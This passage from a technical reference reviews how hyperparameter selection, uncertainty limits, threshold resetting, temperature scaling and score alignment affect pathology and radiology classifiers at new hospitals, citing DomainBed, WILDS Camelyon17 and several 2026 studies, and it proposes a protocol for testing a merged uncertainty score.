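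Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The first used held-out images from the training domains. The second left out each training domain in turn and chose the setting with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. The third, an "oracle" rule, used labelled images from the test domain. To limit the oracle's use of the test domain, they evaluated each setting on those images only once and did not use them to decide when to stop training.

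| Average accuracy on unseen domains, % | Images from training domains | Leaving out a training domain | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL makes the features of different domains statistically similar, and IRM looks for features on which one classifier works in every domain. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. The choice of rule made a larger difference than the choice of method. A paper that used the oracle to choose settings for IRM but not for ordinary training would have reported a 2.2-point advantage for IRM. When the settings for both are chosen using training domains, IRM is one point behind.

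Even when both methods use the oracle, IRM's 0.3-point lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain. The oracle raised IRM's accuracy on that collection from 51.8% to 70.2%. Without it, ordinary training leads by 1.8 points under the oracle (this reference's calculation). Labels from the test domain helped most where the relation between a signal and the label had changed, and the same kind of change would make u point the wrong way at a new hospital.

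Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results as such. By that standard the 2022 formula is incomplete, since it has no procedure for choosing y or the threshold.

Their results also count against leaving out whole hospitals, because leaving out whole domains did worse than using images from the training domains. Most of the gap for ordinary training again comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the two rules are only 0.8 points apart (68.7% and 69.5%). Many of the domains were also very different from each other, such as photographs and cartoons. Hospitals should resemble each other more, which would make a left-out hospital a better test of how the settings will work at the next one.

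### One validation hospital was not enough in WILDS

Koh and colleagues tested that kind of rehearsal on lymph-node slides in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts. Its Camelyon17 task has about 450,000 patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most different.

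They trained a network from scratch with ten random starts and chose its settings by accuracy at the fourth hospital. Average accuracy was 93.2% on unseen patches from the training slides, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Although all ten runs used the same settings, the standard deviation between them was 6.4 points at the fifth hospital. When they instead chose settings by accuracy on patches from the training slides, average accuracy was 98.7% on such patches but only 65.8% at the fifth hospital. Using a separate hospital for validation seems to have helped, but the 4.5-point difference could be due to variation between runs.

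It did not identify the best training method, however.

| Accuracy, % (standard deviation over ten runs) | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| CORAL | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |
| IRM | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |

CORAL and IRM were slightly ahead at the validation hospital but clearly behind at the test hospital. With one validation hospital, someone could easily choose a merged score that suits only that hospital's stain.

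To check that the test patches were not simply harder, Koh and colleagues also moved one of the ten test slides into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The increase also shows how much a single misplaced slide could inflate a result.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports even more variation on the same task. Among models with 95% accuracy on data like the training set, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong image alterations during training only reduced it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other. Miller and colleagues simulated this with everyday photographs by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the variation between models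 much more than doing it to the training set.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) kept the Camelyon17 network fixed and trained many different classifiers on top of it. Different classifiers did best at the validation and test hospitals, so choosing one without labels from the target hospital remained a problem. Labelling 1% of the test hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, was enough to predict each classifier's accuracy on the rest almost perfectly. But all of these patches came from only ten slides, so the result mainly shows that patches from those slides are alike, and doesn't show that a few hundred patches would predict accuracy on the hospital's next patients.

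### What has changed since

The accuracies reported in *WILDS* are out of date. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) tested networks pretrained on other images, and all of them exceeded 90% accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital, with almost no calibration error. A merged score therefore has little room to improve the results on this task, which makes it hard to tell good settings from bad ones. Other tasks are still difficult. For example, the blood-cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested in 2026 lost at least a third of their F1 on images from other sources.

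Several papers from 2026 use more than one test site. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained on two of three X-ray collections and tested on the third, with three runs each. Learning from unlabelled images from several sites raised ROC-AUC by about 0.095. Also hiding the site's identity from the network improved ROC-AUC for some shifts, but not reliably. A study with a single test site could have reported that hiding the site's identity worked or that it failed, depending on the site.

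*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) trained models on data from each Camelyon17 hospital alone, because a developer may have data from only one institution, and reported accuracy for each hospital. For brain MRI and mammography, where single sites had too little data, it trained on all sites but one.

Some collections don't record which hospital each image came from. For one X-ray collection, *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) relied on clues in the file metadata, but did not treat them as confirmation of the hospital. It still met the minimum requirement for any test by keeping all images from the same patient or study on one side of the split.

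Foundation models add another route for leakage, since their training data may include the test slides. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines overlap with The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides and genetic data. Removing every duplicate from a huge training set takes a lot of work, but TCGA's identifiers make it easy to check whether the training set contains test cases. By the paper's standard, any claim that a model generalises requires at least strictly held-out cohorts.

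These studies support stricter tests, but they are weaker evidence of how much selecting settings on the test site inflates results with current foundation models. DomainBed's estimate of about two points from oracle selection dates from 2020 and is for everyday images and drawings.

### Uncertainty limits set on training data

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) showed in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* that uncertainty settings fixed in advance can still give useful results at outside hospitals. They criticised earlier pathology studies for setting limits on u by hand after seeing how uncertainty was distributed in the validation data, which they count as data leakage.

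The classifier was trained on 941 TCGA slides, one per patient, to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The uncertainty u for each patch was the standard deviation of 30 MC dropout predictions.

1. They divided the training data into five parts and repeatedly trained on four, keeping the fifth for predictions.
2. On each fifth part, they chose the patch limit that best separated wrong from right predictions. The criterion was the share of wrong predictions above the limit plus the share of right ones below it.
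3. They discarded patches above the limit, averaged u over the rest of each slide, and chose a slide limit in the same way.
4. They kept the lowest of the five patch limits and the highest of the five slide limits, and applied both unchanged to new slides.

The diagnosis threshold also came from cross-validation on the training data. Dolezal and colleagues took most other training settings from earlier work without tuning them, to reduce the risk of overfitting.

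They then tested the model on 416 patients from CPTAC, a collection from several institutions, and 186 from the Mayo Clinic.

| | CPTAC | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, all cases, ordinary model | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| ROC-AUC, accepted cases | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, all cases, ordinary model | 85.3% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy, accepted cases | 97.5% | 100% |

The comparison is between all patients and those with the most certain predictions, so it doesn't show that using uncertainty corrected any diagnoses. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of predictions fell outside the limits. Someone else has to diagnose those patients, who are the harder cases.

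The limits worked less well on cancers from other organs. The ordinary model recognised 76.3% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas from outside the lung. The model with uncertainty limits accepted 59.4% of them and got 95.2% of those right. If both models gave the same labels, about half of the rejected slides would have been labelled correctly (this reference's calculation). The model with limits also accepted 21.5% of 4,015 tumours that were neither type, for which any answer was wrong. In a separate experiment with ten times as many slides of one type as the other, the limits brought no improvement, though the rarer type had at most 26 training slides. This lack of improvement could matter for metastases, which are much rarer in practice than in balanced test sets.

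Dolezal and colleagues never used u to change a label, so their result is evidence for setting abstention limits on source data, not for a merged score. But P, y and the direction could also be chosen this way. ShiftGuard follows the same principle by using separate sets of images for fitting, setting cut-offs and testing. CALIFUSE avoids part of the problem by giving its two scores equal weights.

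### A protocol for testing a merged score

The following procedure uses labelled slides from five hospitals, A to E, and would keep the choice of settings separate from the test. It is this report's own proposal and combines the practices above.

1. **List the candidates.** Write down every measure, exponent, scale and direction to try, and state whether the method will use unlabelled images from the target hospital. Include the single network's score and the plain average of the ensemble. Check that no slides from hospital E are in the training data, including that of any foundation model.
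2. **Hold out whole hospitals in turn.** Set E aside. Train an ensemble on A, B and C and compute s and u at D, then repeat until each of the four has been the one left out.
3. **Fix the settings.** Choose the candidate that does best on average over the four held-out hospitals, and reject it if it does clearly worse than plain averaging at any of them. Choose its threshold from the same predictions, and choose the threshold for the plain average in the same way.
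4. **Retrain and freeze.** Train the final ensemble on A to D. Don't change any settings after this. If P depends on unlabelled target images, freeze the procedure for calculating it, and apply it to the hospital's natural mix of tissue.
5. **Test once at E.** Compare the merged score with the plain average and the single network on the same patches, both at the frozen thresholds and at equal numbers of false alarms. If the result leads to a new formula, E is no longer an untouched hospital for that formula.
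6. **Give an interval for the difference.** Bootstrap the difference between the merged score and the plain average by slide, or by patient if some have several slides. Repeat the training with new random starts as well, because resampling slides doesn't capture that variation.
7. **Report every hospital, including the worst.** An average can hide a hospital where merging turns many correct labels into wrong ones.

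Testing on one hospital can't show how much results vary between hospitals, however narrow the interval in step 6. That variation can be measured by repeating the procedure with each of the five hospitals as E, choosing the settings again each time. There are ten ways to train on three of the five hospitals and five ways to train on four, so ensembles of five need 75 networks per set of random starts. If the networks are small classifiers on features from a fixed foundation model, the extra computation is minor. Labelled slides are harder to get, and with ten per hospital, as in Camelyon17, the interval for any one hospital will probably be too wide to detect gains as small as those in the 2022 study.

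## Resetting the threshold with data from the new hospital

A hospital can deal with a bad threshold more directly than by computing a merged score. It can keep the softmax score s and either choose a new threshold or correct the scores before applying the old one. Neither option requires an ensemble, and both work with a locked product as long as it returns a score.

### A threshold from a few labelled cases

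A pathologist labels a random sample of local cases, and the unchanged classifier scores them. The hospital then picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy, F1 or share of tumours caught on that sample.

Resetting the threshold is unreliable with a small sample. For the five invented patches at the start of this reference, any threshold between 0.10 and 0.30 or between 0.35 and 0.40 gets four labels right at the target hospital, so five patches are too few to tell which range is better.

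Gao and colleagues measured how many cases it takes to set a threshold for recognising dividing cells on an unseen scanner. Each case is one image with about 30 labelled cells, about 11 of them dividing. The table gives average F1 for two small networks on images not used in the correction. The "unlabelled" columns use a method explained below.

| Local images | ResNet-18, labelled | ResNet-18, unlabelled | ConvNeXt-T, labelled | ConvNeXt-T, unlabelled |
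|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source threshold) | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.740 | 0.705 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.743 | 0.757 | 0.789 | 0.799 |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| 25 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

A threshold set from one labelled image performs much worse than the old threshold. Using two images is slightly better than keeping the old threshold, and using ten gives nearly the full benefit. Gao and colleagues also cite a study of whole-slide scanners by Wen, Rosen and colleagues (2026), which found that a fixed threshold catches a different share of positives on different scanners. According to the study's title, calibration on a few examples makes biomarker predictions more reproducible across scanners.

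Ten images were enough partly because they contained over 100 dividing cells. Positives are scarcer when each slide counts as one case. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold just low enough to catch all ten of its known positive slides. On average, that threshold will catch 10/11, or 91%, of future positives, but there is a 5% chance that it will catch fewer than 74%. With 50 positives, the 74% becomes 94%. If 5% of slides contain tumour, finding 50 positives means labelling about 1,000 slides. (The calculation is this reference's own.)

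### Temperature scaling and logit shifts

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities instead of the threshold. Let z be the tumour logit minus the healthy logit. The corrected score is

s_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)),

where T is the value that best fits the labels of a calibration sample. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5.

The patch from the start of this reference had z = 1.5 and s = 0.82 at the source hospital, and z = −0.5 and s = 0.38 at the target. Temperature scaling with T = 2 raises the target score to 0.44. Like the shrinkage described earlier, it can't change the sign of z, so no two-class label at a threshold of 0.5 changes.

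Adding a constant b to z can change the label. With b = 2, the patch has z = 1.5 again and a score of 0.82. Shifting every logit by b and keeping the threshold at 0.5 gives the same labels as lowering the threshold on the original score to 1/(1 + exp(b)), which is 0.12 for b = 2.

A temperature fitted at the source hospital may barely improve calibration at the target. In the blood-cell study by Sharma and Tapadiva, it reduced expected calibration error on the other image sources only from 0.35 to 0.32. The classifiers were already well calibrated at the source, so the best temperature there was close to 1. A temperature fitted with labels from each target reduced the error to 0.07. Neither temperature could recover any of the lost F1, because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted cell types.

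### Correcting for a different share of positives

If only the share of positives has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π_s be the share at the source and π_t the share at the target. Then

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [π_t/(1 − π_t)] / [π_s/(1 − π_s)].

The factor is the same for every case, so this is another constant shift of the logit.

The shares can differ a lot. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from a collection called iCAD. Moving from Duke to Emory multiplies the odds by (27/76)/(36/42), or 0.41. A score of 0.60, calibrated at Duke, becomes 0.38 at Emory, and the threshold of 0.5 on the corrected score equals 0.71 on the original one. For iCAD the factor is about 260, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.72.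 That correction depends on just two benign cases. If there had been four, the result would be 0.57. (The corrections are this reference's own.)

The formula needs only a count of local diagnoses, not labelled images, but it assumes that malignant and benign masses each look the same at both sites. That assumption is doubtful here because Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older.

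Some methods estimate the share of positives at the new hospital from unlabelled scores. One corrects all the scores using a guess at the share, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. A new scanner can make this estimate badly wrong. If the scanner lowers every score, positives appear to be rarer, and the correction lowers the scores further. On one scanner, one of Gao and colleagues' networks labelled 21% of cells as dividing when 35% were, and three estimators of this kind put the share at 4% to 9%. On another, the network labelled 58% as dividing when 38% were, and the estimates were 61% to 67%. The corrections reduced average F1 from 0.725 to between 0.52 and 0.55. In Sharma and Tapadiva's tests, one of the same estimators reduced F1 in all 18 combinations of image source and cell-type mix.

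### Aligning scores without labels

The opposite approach assumes that the share of positives has stayed the same and attributes any change in the scores to the images. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) describe a three-step version, called unsupervised prediction alignment, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*.

1. Collect the scores of a reference set from the source hospital and of unlabelled cases from the new scanner.
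2. Match the two distributions by percentile. If 90% of the new scanner's scores are below 0.30 and 90% of the reference scores are below 0.62, then 0.30 becomes 0.62. Straight lines fill the gaps between matched points.
3. Apply this conversion to every new case and keep the old threshold.

Researchers trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms and set its threshold on images from one make of scanner so that sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images cleared). They then tested it on three other makes. On the worst affected make, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.295 to 0.651 after alignment. On the other two, it fell slightly, from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640, though alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

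The result was similar for lymph-node patches from two Camelyon17 hospitals. Resetting the threshold changed the sum from 0.868 to 0.864 at one hospital and from 0.859 to 0.863 at the other. Half the patches were tumour, so accuracy went from 93.4% to 93.2% at the first and from 93.0% to 93.2% at the second (this reference's conversion). The old threshold had produced more of one kind of error than the other but had barely reduced accuracy.

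Roschewitz and colleagues found that about 250 unlabelled mammography cases, or 1,000 images, were enough to restore the error balance, and that 500 cases gave stable, near-optimal results. Many screening sites see 500 cases within days. In a simulated software update that sharpened the images, refitting on the previous two weeks' cases quickly corrected the balance. For a real product, regulators would have to agree to such automatic changes in advance.

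Alignment fails if the mix of patients has changed. Suppose half the source patches are tumour and the classifier labels half of them positive. Alignment makes it label half the target patches positive too. If only 10% of those are tumour, at least 40% of all target patches become false alarms, even if the ranking is perfect. A different mix of tumour subtypes can also cause errors. A hospital with more lobular carcinoma has more low-scoring tumours, so alignment raises the scores, and some healthy patches become positive even though they look the same as before. (Both examples are this reference's own.) The Camelyon17 test could not reveal the problem with a changed tumour rate because every hospital's set was half tumour.

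Gao and colleagues did test it, by removing cells at random to change the share that were dividing. They also tried another way to correct the scores without labels, using a large foundation model that performs well on the new scanner. Both models score the same unlabelled cells, and the constant b is chosen to bring the small network's probabilities as close as possible to the foundation model's. At the best b, the two models' average probabilities are equal, so the small network's estimate of the share of positives comes from the foundation model. The F1 values below are for ResNet-18 and are comparable only within a column.

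| Correction | Natural share (35–43%) | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Alignment to source scores | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| Constant from foundation model | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
| Threshold from local labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

When the share changed, alignment was worse than no correction. The constant from the foundation model helped in every column, and five unlabelled images were nearly enough to fit it, but it also passes on the foundation model's mistakes. One foundation model's own threshold was unusually low, and using that model as the reference lowered F1 on one scanner from 0.778 to 0.748. All these results come from breast cancer images from three scanners.

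### Correcting features with a single slide

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) corrects the features instead of the scores, and uses only the slide being processed. For each region of a slide, the method compares the slide's other regions with similar regions from the source scanner and takes the median difference. It then uses a formula learned from slides scanned on several devices to convert this difference into an estimate of the scanner's effect on the region, and subtracts that estimate from the region's features.

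The study used 48 slides, each imaged on five scanners, with ten matched regions per slide. The correction reduced the average distance between a region's features on the source scanner and its features on another scanner by 39% for one foundation model and 21% for a second. Without that other scanner in the training data, the reductions were 26% and 16%.

More than 90% of the reduction remained when the comparison regions came from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, so most of the benefit didn't depend on using the same slide. The new hospital needs no labels or additional slides, but the developer needs slides that have been rescanned on several devices. Each training run here used 32 such slides.

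Smaller distances don't necessarily mean better diagnoses, and Hou and Huang didn't measure diagnostic accuracy on real slides. They also didn't test differences in staining, because all the scans came from the same stained slides. For prostate biopsies, they planned to use benign glands and connective tissue for comparison, but only 29 of 105 scans had enough of both. Sampling four times as densely raised this to 58.

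### When the threshold isn't the problem

Temperature scaling, logit shifts and alignment keep the scores in the same order, so none of them can raise ROC-AUC. No threshold would have made the prostate MRI network described earlier useful on scans from other manufacturers' scanners, where its performance fell to chance level.

A new threshold can leave much of the loss uncorrected even when the ranking is only somewhat worse. With a threshold from local labels, Gao and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached an F1 of 0.762, compared with 0.814 for the foundation model it was trained to imitate. They raised F1 to 0.777 by using unlabelled images to recalculate the averages stored in its batch normalisation layers, which can change the ranking, and then adding a constant. Retraining on those images with the foundation model's outputs raised F1 to 0.788. Recalculating the averages from only one image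 lowered F1 to 0.715, from 0.725 with no correction.

Other changes are harder to fix. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes cases where a disease looks different in the new population, which can't be corrected without strong assumptions about the difference. It also describes cases where hospitals define the classes differently, which may require experts to relabel some of the data.

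### What a merged score would have to show

Resetting the threshold on the softmax score s takes little effort, so a merged score needs to offer something that resetting doesn't, such as better performance without any labels from the new hospital. A fair test would fix the thresholds for both scores at the source hospital. It would also include s after alignment using unlabelled cases from the new hospital, since most hospitals can easily collect a few hundred.

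The other would be a gain that remains after each score gets its own threshold from the same local labels. Such a gain would have to come from better ranking, and it would also have to exceed the gain from a plain average of the ensemble. In the 2022 study, the merged score was only 0.001 more accurate than that average when each had its best threshold.

The Swedish patches are a poor test of the first kind of gain, because the softmax threshold hardly needed correcting there. The slides that Thiringer and colleagues scanned on five devices would be a better test.

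A gain without labels would also be worth only as much as the labelling it saves. On the dividing cells, a merged score that raised ResNet-18's F1 from 0.725 to 0.745 would match a threshold set with about five labelled images and lose to one set with ten. (The merged score here is hypothetical, as nobody has tested one on this task.)

In one situation, u could replace local labels. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, consider a new hospital where the mix of images differs but each image has the same chance of being tumour as before. They prove that a score's calibration carries over if and only if, among images with the same score, the average chance of tumour is the same at both hospitals.

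In an example made up for this reference, suppose that half the source patches with s = 0.4 have a low u and 20% of those are tumour, while the other half have a high u and 60% of those are tumour. Overall, 40% are tumour, so s is calibrated. If three quarters of such patches at the new hospital have a high u, the overall share rises to 50% and s is no longer calibrated. A score fitted to both s and u at the source would still give the right probabilities, 20% and 60%, without any local labels, but only if a high u still means a 60% chance of tumour at the new hospital.
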